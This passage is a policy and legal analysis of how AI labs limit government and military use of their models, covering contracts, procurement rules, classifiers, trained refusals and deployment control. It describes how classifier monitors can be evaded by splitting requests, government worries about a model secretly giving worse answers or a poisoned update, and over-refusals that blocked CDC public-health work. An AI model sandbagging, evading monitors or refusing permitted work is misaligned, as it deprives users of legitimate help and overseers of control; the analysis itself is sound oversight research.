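Chae and colleagues propose three connected documents for each model: a card with standardized safety information, a usage policy based on a common template, and a license designed for AI models that includes the policy. This would remove the contradiction and give users clearer notice of the rules. It would not make the weights easier to copyright, and they accept that violations would remain hard to detect. They therefore want websites such as Hugging Face to make users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, and to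 remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures could influence ordinary software developers, but they could not take a model away from a military that already had a copy.

### What terms achieve without a court

The case for terms of use depends more on what labs and customers do out of court than on lawsuits. When a model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab can close an account for breaching the terms without a judge's permission. Henderson and Lemley add that a banned user who bypasses the login system could face better-established legal claims. But to close an account, the lab has to find out about the breach and control access to the model. Anthropic could do neither in its classified work for the Pentagon.

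Usage policies can also shape the model itself. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Klyman quotes, the company removed some sexual content that violated its policies from the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. A rule can therefore affect users who have never read it, which is useful because people tend not to read terms, as Davidson and colleagues note.

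Companies are more likely to read a lab's terms of use. Klyman expects most corporate users to comply even with the licenses of open models, because breaking them is legally risky. Henderson and Lemley agree that a company may prefer to follow a term that might be unenforceable than to fight a long lawsuit over it. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, which found that people feel they should honor contracts even when the law would not enforce them. Terms could therefore be more effective against a defense contractor than against the agency it supplies, since the contractor has other customers and a reputation to protect.

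Terms of use also record what the customer agreed to. If a dispute becomes public, the lab can point to a rule the customer accepted, which is harder to dismiss than a press release from the lab. If the terms don't prohibit the disputed use, the customer can point to them as evidence that the lab never ruled it out.

Despite these benefits, terms can discourage careful people more than malicious ones. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Llama 3.2's license, which barred users from deliberately getting around the model's safety measures and made no exception for researchers looking for flaws in good faith. They also worry that legislators will mistake unenforceable terms for protection. California's AI Transparency Act, for instance, requires AI providers to include a license clause obliging licensees to preserve the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. Henderson and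 Lemley would rather legislatures ban harmful uses directly, because a statute also binds people who never agreed to a lab's terms.

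## What does a restriction in a government contract do?

Contractors routinely restrict how the US government uses their products. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, makes this point in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, because much of the commentary on the Anthropic dispute assumed that the company had asked for something unheard of. A negotiated restriction avoids some weaknesses of standard terms of use. Both sides have signed it, so nobody doubts that a contract exists, and they can define words that a general policy leaves vague. Such a restriction is still harder to enforce against the government than against a private company, because the government has powers that private customers lack.

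### An unusual customer

The government can end most federal contracts whenever it likes, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. This is called termination for convenience. The government generally pays for the work already done and the cost of winding up, but not for the supplier's expected future profit. Under many contracts, it can also order changes without the supplier's consent. A lab that wins a restriction therefore can't rely on the contract to keep the government as a customer.

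If the supplier and the government disagree about what the contract allows, the supplier typically has to keep working while they resolve the dispute. The supplier seeks relief afterwards, and the remedy is usually money. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes this process under the Contract Disputes Act, which governs most such disagreements.

If a lab finds out in June that an agency broke a restriction in March, it can file a claim, but it must keep supplying the model while the claim is pending. If it cuts the agency off, the government may accuse it of breaching the contract. A decision may take a year or more, and by then the agency will have used the answers it wanted. Damages would be as hard to prove as in a suit over standard terms, since the agency has paid for its queries.

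This process works reasonably well when money can repair the harm, as in disputes about late deliveries or unpaid bills. Money usually can't repair the harm from breaking a limit on surveillance or weapons, so the process works badly for those restrictions.

### How agencies buy AI

How much of this applies to a lab depends on how the agency buys the model. The most common route for AI is Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchases. Part 12 covers products that companies already sell on the open market. It limits the government's ability to impose requirements that are not customary in that market, so the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. An agency can ask for broader rights, but the seller has to agree and often wants something in return.

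The seller's terms also tend to prevail when an agency adds an AI feature, such as Microsoft Copilot, to software it already licenses. To change the terms for the AI, the agency would have to reopen the whole agreement.

Agencies can also order from a schedule, a catalog of master agreements. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates these agreements. Tillipman explains that an agency ordering this way inherits the terms GSA accepted and has little authority to change them. If GSA accepted a lab's usage policy, the agency generally cannot override it. By the same logic, if GSA negotiated the policy out of the agreement, the policy would not apply to any agency ordering under that agreement.

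A negotiated procurement under FAR Part 15 gives an agency the most freedom within the FAR to write its own terms on use, data and oversight. Neither side's standard terms prevail automatically. But the process is slow and involves a lot of procedure, so agencies often avoid it for AI.

The last route, an other transaction agreement, is outside the FAR. It has almost no default terms, so each side gets what it can negotiate. The Pentagon used this route in 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Pentagon's guide, these agreements are not subject to the Contract Disputes Act, so a lab that signs one has neither an automatic duty under the act to keep working during a dispute nor an automatic right to use the act's claims process.

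An other transaction agreement could therefore protect a lab better than an ordinary contract. The lab could ask for the right to suspend service as soon as it had reason to suspect a breach, and for an outside arbitrator to rule within days. The clauses OpenAI has published from its 2026 agreement include neither. OpenAI also hasn't said what type of contract it signed. Tillipman considers this a serious omission because outsiders need to know the type to judge whether the limits are enforceable. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reports that Google's classified work is an amendment to its earlier $200 million contract, so it is probably an other transaction agreement too.

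These routes concern the contract that the government signs. When an integrator holds that contract, even a strong clause in the lab's own direct agreement with the Pentagon might not cover the system in which the military mostly uses the lab's model.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In a strategy memo issued on January 9, Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also wrote that the Pentagon must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

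The second instruction may go further than the first. A contract clause determines what the Pentagon has a right to do, but a model can still refuse a request that the contract permits. Tillipman reads the phrase about usage policy constraints as covering technical safeguards as well as written rules. That reading is plausible, though the memo does not mention classifiers or refusals.

Other parts of the memo weaken a lab's bargaining position. Program managers must insist on modular systems, so that the Pentagon can replace one component without help from the main contractor. A lab whose model is easy to replace has less leverage. Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

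The case for a uniform rule is reasonable. A military that uses dozens of AI products would struggle to train its staff on a different list of forbidden missions for each one, and elected governments rather than suppliers normally decide what soldiers may do. But the rule also leaves the government to manage the risks that vendors' restrictions used to address. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the Pentagon is taking on this work while retirements, buyouts and layoffs shrink the workforce that would have to do it.

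The wording reached major contracts before the 180-day deadline, which has now passed. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in February, and Google accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon's contracting-policy chief sent acquisition leaders guidance on a related subject, President Trump's directives that government AI be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

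### A similar clause for civilian agencies

GSA proposed a similar rule for its own contracts on March 6. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing a task because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

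The draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a lab could have kept refusals it had trained into the model, at least if only retraining could remove them. A separate filter that enforced the lab's usage policy would have been much harder to defend, because the lab can switch it off without changing the model.

GSA circulated the draft as part of a routine update to its schedules rather than through formal rulemaking (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). Vendors objected, and GSA extended the comment period. On June 17 it published a revised draft without the broad license or the ban on refusals. Both had been among contractors' main practical concerns (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Under the revised draft, the government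 could use a model only for the purposes and work defined in the contract or order. The license covered only commercially available features needed to fulfill the contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking is complete. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on October 19 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation. Will describes what changed after June but does not mention a return to the March draft's broad license.

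The final clause still takes priority over a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). How much this weakens a lab's usage policy depends on what the clause covers. Much of it concerns protecting government data, and a lab's ban on building weapons, for example, does not obviously conflict with rules about storing and deleting prompts.

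Two other provisions could still put pressure on a lab's own rules. The government may suspend a model's use at any time and may test it for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that nobody knows exactly what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final clause much less open to political abuse than the earlier drafts but warns that it leaves officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

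Vendors thus got better results from GSA's public comment process than Anthropic got from private talks with the Pentagon. GSA was writing one clause for the whole industry and would have had fewer suppliers if many had refused it, whereas the Pentagon could replace a single lab with its competitors. Anthropic kept GSA as a customer. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that on October 27 GSA expanded a deal that gives federal agencies 40% off their use of Claude.

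### Three wordings of the same limits

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say they oppose the use of their models for mass domestic surveillance and for autonomous weapons without human control. The contract language they sought or accepted differs a great deal, and so does the evidence for it. Anthropic's own statements and court records document its position, though its full agreement with the Pentagon is not public. OpenAI has published excerpts of its agreement. Google's wording is known only from a report by The Information, which other outlets have repeated.

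Anthropic wanted its two exceptions to be outright prohibitions that applied even when the government considered a use lawful. The Pentagon rejected that feature. Such a prohibition rules out conduct that the law may allow, so a private company is deciding that some lawful government activity is off-limits, at least with its product. The prohibitions also didn't settle how much surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance, which has no agreed threshold.

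OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes a clause that lets the Pentagon use the company's system "for all lawful purposes", followed by limits that mostly refer to existing law and policy. One limit says the system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit therefore has no effect in cases where none of these requires human control.

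The clause also cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, for its requirement that such systems undergo rigorous testing. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and because it is a policy rather than a statute, the Pentagon can revise it without Congress.

OpenAI answers this concern by saying that the agreement refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so its system would have to meet the current standards even if the government later relaxed them. If that is right, the contract adds a restriction beyond the law. Tillipman finds only limited support for this claim in the published text. The clause gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties had that version in mind. But the text does not state that later changes have no effect, and it gives no such dates for the surveillance laws.

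The original surveillance clause was even weaker. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities", where "these authorities" meant the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes and other rules. An agency could argue that its monitoring had constraints, however loose, and followed all the listed rules.

On March 2, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced two additional sentences for the contract. The first states that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data it has bought commercially. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would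 not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance is not in the two sentences OpenAI quoted.

The amendment improves the contract considerably. Its ban applies even to surveillance that is not "mass", and it explicitly addresses bought data. Its main weakness is the word "intentionally". Intelligence agencies often collect information about people they are not targeting, and OpenAI's published excerpts do not define "domestic surveillance". An agency that learns a great deal about Americans while looking for somebody else could say it never intended to watch them. Tillipman suggests closing this gap with either a definition that covers foreseeable incidental results or procedures that treat such results as regulated events.

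Google's reported wording is the loosest of the three. It lists two uses that are outside the system's purpose and for which it "should not be used". One is mass domestic surveillance, and the other is autonomous weapons, which covers choosing their targets. The sentence ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "should not" may express only a shared expectation, whereas "shall not" normally creates a duty. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, Google has accepted domestic mass surveillance under human oversight.

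The same agreement reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calls the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His description fits the reported excerpts well, although another clause in the contract could change their effect.

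### One data purchase under three agreements

An example makes the differences clearer. Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the records. Suppose a Pentagon office buys the records for an American city and asks a model to find every phone that was at two protests and list where each phone is at night. The office's lawyers conclude that this is lawful because any company could buy the same data, but no court has ruled on the program.

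Under the prohibition that Anthropic sought, the lawyers' opinion would not matter, because the ban would cover lawful surveillance too. The only question would be whether the search was mass surveillance of Americans, and searching a whole city's phones to identify protesters very probably is. Both sides would interpret the clause, and neither would automatically be bound by the other's reading. Anthropic could object, claim a breach or use any right it had to end the agreement. But it would have to learn of the search first, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

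A smaller search would be harder to classify. If the office looked up ten named people, Anthropic might say the search was part of a larger surveillance program, while the Pentagon might call it an ordinary investigation. The ban could fail here even if Anthropic knew all the facts.

Under OpenAI's original text, the office would have a good argument that it had not breached the contract. It could cite its lawyers' opinion, and it could use some internal rule on who could see the results as proof that the monitoring was not "unconstrained". The Pentagon would be interpreting both the law and a contract that mostly repeats the law.

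OpenAI's amended text changes the answer, because its second sentence specifically prohibits what the office is doing, which is deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data. The lawyers could reply that the ban applies only so far as it is "consistent with applicable laws", and that the law allows the purchase. This reply is weak, because if the clause allowed every lawful use of bought data, the explicit reference to such data would add almost nothing. Tillipman is less optimistic, because she thinks the phrase refers to legal authorities that the Pentagon, rather than OpenAI, interprets and applies.

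The office would be in a stronger position if it said that it was looking for a foreign agent who might have attended the protests, and that it needed the other phones' records to rule people out. The model would produce much the same list of Americans and their homes, but the office could now argue that it did not intend to conduct domestic surveillance. OpenAI would then have to prove that the stated purpose was false or too broad.

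If OpenAI concluded that the office had breached the agreement, it could complain to the Pentagon or seek whatever remedy the full contract provides. OpenAI says it could also end the agreement over a violation, but it has not published the terms covering notice, the Pentagon's chance to correct a breach, or how disputes are resolved. It also says it keeps full discretion over its technical safeguards, which might block the search before any legal dispute began.

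Google could enforce little under the reported wording of its contract. The office could say that "should not" creates no obligation, that a human analyst supervised the search, and that the search was a lawful operational decision, which Google has no right to veto. If a Google filter blocked the request, the government could ask Google to help adjust the filter. Google could still protest privately or publicly, and it may have termination rights that the press has not reported.

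A contract can therefore restrict a government more than existing law does, but whether it does depends on small changes in wording. OpenAI's amended clause is more precise about bought data than a ban on "mass surveillance". Anthropic's approach is stronger in that the ban applies even if the agency shows that its conduct was lawful. A better clause would combine the two by naming the kind of data it covers and applying regardless of the search's purpose or legality.

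### When the customer forbids restrictions

A government can use a contract to limit its suppliers' power to restrict how it uses their services. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in October 2025 that, according to leaked documents, the contract bars the companies from suspending or withdrawing Israeli agencies' access to the service, even if an agency violates the companies' terms of service.

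If the report is accurate, the two companies' ordinary usage policies have little practical force in this contract. The companies could still tell an Israeli agency that it had broken a rule, but they have given up the sanction that lets a cloud company enforce its rules without going to court. Google's reported agreement with the Pentagon is less extreme on this point. Google gets no veto over lawful operational decisions, but nothing in the reported excerpts prevents it from leaving.

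### The case against regulation by contract

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. She objects to private agreements deciding questions that normally call for public debate and durable rules, not to vendors' right to set limits. OpenAI announced its deal after a few days of negotiation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He then announced the amendment in a post on X. If a company can repair a surveillance clause over a weekend, it could weaken one just as quickly.

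Her second argument is that when a contract permits any lawful use, the government decides what is lawful at the moment of use, and a supplier that disagrees can usually only seek relief later. Laws such as the Fourth Amendment still apply whatever the contract says, but a lab usually can't sue to protect the constitutional rights of people whose data is in a dataset.

A contract clause that only repeats the law can also be useful because, as Tillipman acknowledges, it can change the remedies even if it does not change the rules. OpenAI could not ordinarily bring a Fourth Amendment case on behalf of strangers, but it could argue that an illegal search had breached its own agreement. One more party would then have a legal reason to object, if it found out about the search.

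Termination is a lab's strongest contractual remedy, but it withdraws the model from every use, including the many the lab supports, and cannot undo the use that caused the dispute. The government may also prevent the lab from withdrawing its model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had become heavily dependent on Claude. According to that report, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement.

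When the government buys quickly on commercial terms, it often fails to secure audit rights, data protections and information about how a product works. Tillipman considers this the more serious failure. She adds that punishing Anthropic for bargaining hard makes the problem worse, because companies that are afraid to negotiate will stay silent when the government's terms are inadequate.

Even if a restriction in one lab's agreement is perfectly drafted, the government can buy a similar model from another lab without it. Altman told OpenAI's employees that he expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the Pentagon in effect, "We'll do whatever you want."

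## Can a lab see or stop what a government does with its model?

A technical control can stop a forbidden request before the model answers it, which a contract can't do. A lab that runs the model can watch for misuse and block it without proving a breach or waiting for a court. On classified networks, though, someone other than the lab has often run the model.

### Claude Gov

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has a usage policy.

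Claude Gov, which the Pentagon had used since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, had only part of this protection. Anthropic had trained the model, and the partners had accepted a usage policy, though a looser one. The only remaining real-time safeguard was the monitor whose risk scores Anthropic couldn't read. Only people on the customer's side could see a high score, and only if they checked.

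Anthropic had no access to the installed model, which did not change by itself. To fix a problem, Anthropic would have had to supply a complete replacement, whereas a software company can usually send out a patch. The cloud providers and the Pentagon would then have tested the new model with prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic did not help run those tests and could only respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

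This lack of access was useful to Anthropic in court. In a memo on March 2, 2026, Emil Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated the warning in a declaration on March 17, but a week later discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the danger was a new version that Anthropic had "poisoned". The District Court replied that many defense suppliers could tamper with an update. But Gregory Katsas, one of the appeals judges who later sided with the Pentagon, told the lawyers at the hearing to forget about the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still be worried that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*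 (2026).

But a company that can't sabotage a model during an operation also can't stop a forbidden use of it. Suppose Anthropic had learned from a newspaper that a Pentagon office was using Claude for mass surveillance. It could have declined to supply the next model, which is a serious threat when models improve every few months, but the office could have kept using the model it already had.

### OpenAI's safety stack

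OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon avoids this weakness. Under the design it announced in February 2026, the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the technical safeguards around them. The company said it would not supply models without safety training, and that it would run and update classifiers to "independently verify" that the Pentagon was respecting OpenAI's red lines. These include Anthropic's two red lines and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

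OpenAI has not explained how the classifiers work in this deployment. In such systems, one classifier usually screens the analyst's prompt, and another may check the model's answer before the analyst receives it. When the lab learns of a new kind of misuse, it can retrain the classifiers without replacing the model. If OpenAI's system works this way, the company has much more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

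A classifier analyzes only text, but the red lines depend on facts outside the text. A request to list where several hundred phones spend each night looks like surveillance, but the text may not show whether the phones belong to Americans or whether a court has issued a warrant. An office could also divide the task into small requests that each look harmless. An integrator's software might do this without anyone intending to evade the classifier, because it routinely breaks a user's question into several prompts. A strict classifier would catch more of these cases, but it would also block more legitimate intelligence work.

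It is also unclear how much OpenAI's staff can see. Prompts on a classified network may be classified, so only people with the right clearances could review them. OpenAI says it will have cleared staff "in the loop", but its announcement doesn't explain what they can read, how long the system keeps its records, or who decides what to do about a flagged request. Without those details, the claim that OpenAI can "independently verify" compliance is hard to assess. A classifier may enforce a limit by blocking a prompt that nobody reads, but independent verification requires someone outside the Pentagon to receive the results.

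Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's employees, which The Information published. He was writing about a competitor, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with his company, and his phrase is not evidence that the classifiers fail. Still, the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's original complaint about Anthropic. Michael had warned that a supplier could change a model's behavior mid-operation. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the system, which gives it more of that power than Anthropic had.

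There is little evidence about how the design has worked since February. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". In September, The Intercept (2026) published findings from more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents covering Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but many were heavily redacted. The Pentagon's checks on OpenAI's products have been more visible than any checks by OpenAI on how the Pentagon uses them. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work on August 31, after months of security testing.

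### Does a cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI also argues that its system can't power fully autonomous weapons, because these would require "edge deployment". That means running the model on a device in the field, such as a drone's own computer, rather than in a data center. The link is reasonable, because a drone can't reach a distant server if an enemy jams its radio. Even with a good connection, a large language model may respond too slowly to guide an aircraft in its final approach.

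However, the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what people do, not on where the computer is. Directive 3000.09 defines it as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A model in a data center could choose targets from drone video and send the coordinates to aircraft that use simpler onboard software to fly the attack. If nobody had to approve the targets, the whole system would meet the definition, even though the language model ran only in the cloud. The system would fail without a connection, but US forces already control many drones by satellite.

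The war in Iran shows how closely a cloud model can be involved in a strike. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". None of these uses required Claude to run on a weapon. If people approved each strike, as Amodei has said of one of them, their approval kept Claude from being part of an autonomous weapon, not the location of the servers.

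OpenAI's promise also covers only the models it supplies under this agreement. Its openly released models, which were part of the Pentagon's drone-swarm trial, can run on any computer that is powerful enough, including one in the field.

Cloud-only deployment rules out a weapon that carries OpenAI's restricted models on board and keeps fighting after it loses contact, which is one of the uses that most worry critics. It also keeps the models where OpenAI can run its classifiers. But for a weapon that stays connected, OpenAI has to rely on those classifiers, the contract and the Pentagon's own rules.

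### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Any filter will sometimes block requests that the contract permits. OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its system for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. The clauses it has published do not establish which prevails when a filter blocks a lawful request.

The Pentagon could argue that a filter blocking lawful work takes away a right it has paid for, and that the contract mentions "operational requirements" right after "applicable law". OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon has a right to use "the AI System", which includes the filters, and that the same sentence refers to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". On this wording, OpenAI has the better argument, because permission to use a product for any lawful purpose isn't normally a promise that the product will do everything the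 buyer wants.

Altman went further and told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to override the refusal, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon’s Classified Networks*. A contract term saying so would give OpenAI a way to stop uses its model refuses, but the clauses OpenAI has published don't include one.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon that sought a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same version number. OpenAI says the text is an earlier draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only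 for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

OpenAI's explanation may be true, since agencies do release the wrong documents. The February 6 signature also came three weeks before OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks, so later terms could have replaced the clause. If the clause were still in force, the Pentagon could treat frequent refusals as a breach, and OpenAI would have much less practical discretion over its filters. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the phrase, so at least some officials see refusals as a defect the supplier should reduce.

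Google's reported contract addresses the conflict more directly by requiring the company to "assist in adjusting" its filters, as quoted by 9to5Google. That phrase may leave Google some room to discuss how to make a change or to suggest a narrower one. But Google would have little basis for refusing, because it also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

This arrangement lets agencies get mistaken blocks fixed quickly, but the filter is no longer an independent limit. Google can use the filter to catch accidental misuse or a rogue employee, but not to resist a policy that the Pentagon has adopted deliberately. A contract could avoid both slow corrections and the loss of an independent limit by promising a review of each disputed block within hours and leaving the lab with the final decision on a short list of categories. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published such a procedure.

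### Refusals that travel with the model

A lab can also limit a model by rewarding it during training for declining certain requests. The tendency to decline becomes part of the weights, so the model refuses wherever it runs, even on a network the lab can't reach. Training was the only technical way Anthropic could affect Claude Gov's answers.

Trained refusals have some of the same weaknesses as classifiers. If an analyst asks which vehicles are near a bridge, the question looks the same whether the next step is a traffic report or an air strike. The customer can also find many of the refusals in testing and reject the model. If the weights are open, users can also retrain the model to refuse less.

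A trained refusal can look like a hidden defect to the customer. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, describes the government's concern that Anthropic might have built undisclosed guardrails into Claude to apply its own moral views, which could put troops and civilians at risk. A model that secretly gave worse answers on purpose would be much more dangerous than one that openly refused, because a user who sees a refusal can turn to another tool. The District Court found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of sabotage, but the general worry is reasonable. A lab could reduce it by giving the customer a list of the tasks it has trained the model to refuse.

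Refusals also block legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found in 2025 with the commercial version of Claude. The court's account doesn't describe the prompts that Claude refused or establish whether training or a separate safeguard caused the refusals. The problem could arise because public-health agencies and people who want to spread a dangerous pathogen both have reasons to ask about it, and the text of a question may not reveal who is asking.

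To fix the CDC's problem, Anthropic had to know about it and be able to change something. In the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic would have depended on the customer to report the refusals. If the model's training had caused them, the company might have had to train and deliver a replacement.

### Four deployments compared

The table compares four ways of deploying a model. The first row is based on OpenAI's description of its Pentagon system, and the second on the court's findings about Claude Gov.

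| Deployment | Who sees the prompts | Who can block a request | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service with safeguards run by the lab | The agency and the lab's automated classifiers; OpenAI has not explained how much its staff can read | The lab, through classifiers and trained refusals | The lab, subject to the contract |
| Government cloud, through an integrator | The agency and possibly its contractors, but not the lab | The agency or its contractors; the lab only through refusals trained in advance | The agency or its contractors; the lab can only decline to supply new models |
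| Ordinary commercial service | The customer and the lab's automated safeguards; the lab's staff if its privacy terms allow | The lab, in real time | The lab, almost immediately |
| Downloaded weights | The user | The user, who can also train refusals away | Nobody but the user |

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that effectively forced it to deactivate two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their public launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. So a government can also use a lab's ability to switch off a hosted model, by giving orders to the lab.

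Removing a model from a customer's own systems takes much longer. When the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude, it gave its components 180 days to do so. Even a lab with a contractual right to withdraw its model would have to wait while the customer replaced it.

### What Microsoft could see

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a military customer because of how the customer was using them. Microsoft was acting mainly as a cloud company rather than a model developer, but the case is useful because Microsoft ran the servers.

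In May, Microsoft (2025) had already said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines or what happened in the Israeli defense ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

On August 6, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review, and on September 25 Microsoft told Israel's defense ministry that it was disabling specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

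Microsoft reached this decision without reading any of the customer's files. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had relied on the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A cloud company can therefore learn a good deal from what a customer buys and how much it uses, without looking at the content. Anthropic, which did not run the machines behind Claude Gov, would probably have had much less of this evidence.

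Yet Microsoft had most of these records before August, and its earlier review had found no violation. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A lab that made similar commitments to a government might run every server and still need a journalist's reporting to know where to look for violations.

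The remedy was also partial, since Microsoft kept working with the Israeli military on other things, including cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups urged it to suspend all business contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. Smith also didn't say in his announcement what had happened to the recordings. Still, Microsoft enforced a term of service against a military customer, which it could not have done with a usage policy alone. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the power to do this in their cloud contract with Israel.

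Microsoft's review in May also described emergency help that the company gave the Israeli government to find hostages after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Microsoft approved some requests and denied others. It could exercise this closer control because the requests came one at a time. A company can't judge millions of routine queries in the same way.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of US operations in Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of an AI platform that runs Claude. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

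No public evidence shows that Claude caused the mistake. Officials cited by the New York Times said a preliminary investigation pointed to outdated targeting data, according to Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. A guest on Science Friday, a US radio program, said US officials also considered it unlikely that AI was to blame. Claude could still have played a role, since a model can pass on old data that somebody else entered. Amnesty International USA reported that in June the Pentagon had still not released its investigation, and that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until it did.

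Amodei also said that the strike had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". He could say this without knowing what Claude did, because the ban covers weapons that act without human control. If a person approved the strike, any help from Claude in finding or ranking the target was permitted. But Anthropic couldn't check whether a person had approved it, or how carefully, and had to rely on what the Pentagon said about its own procedures.

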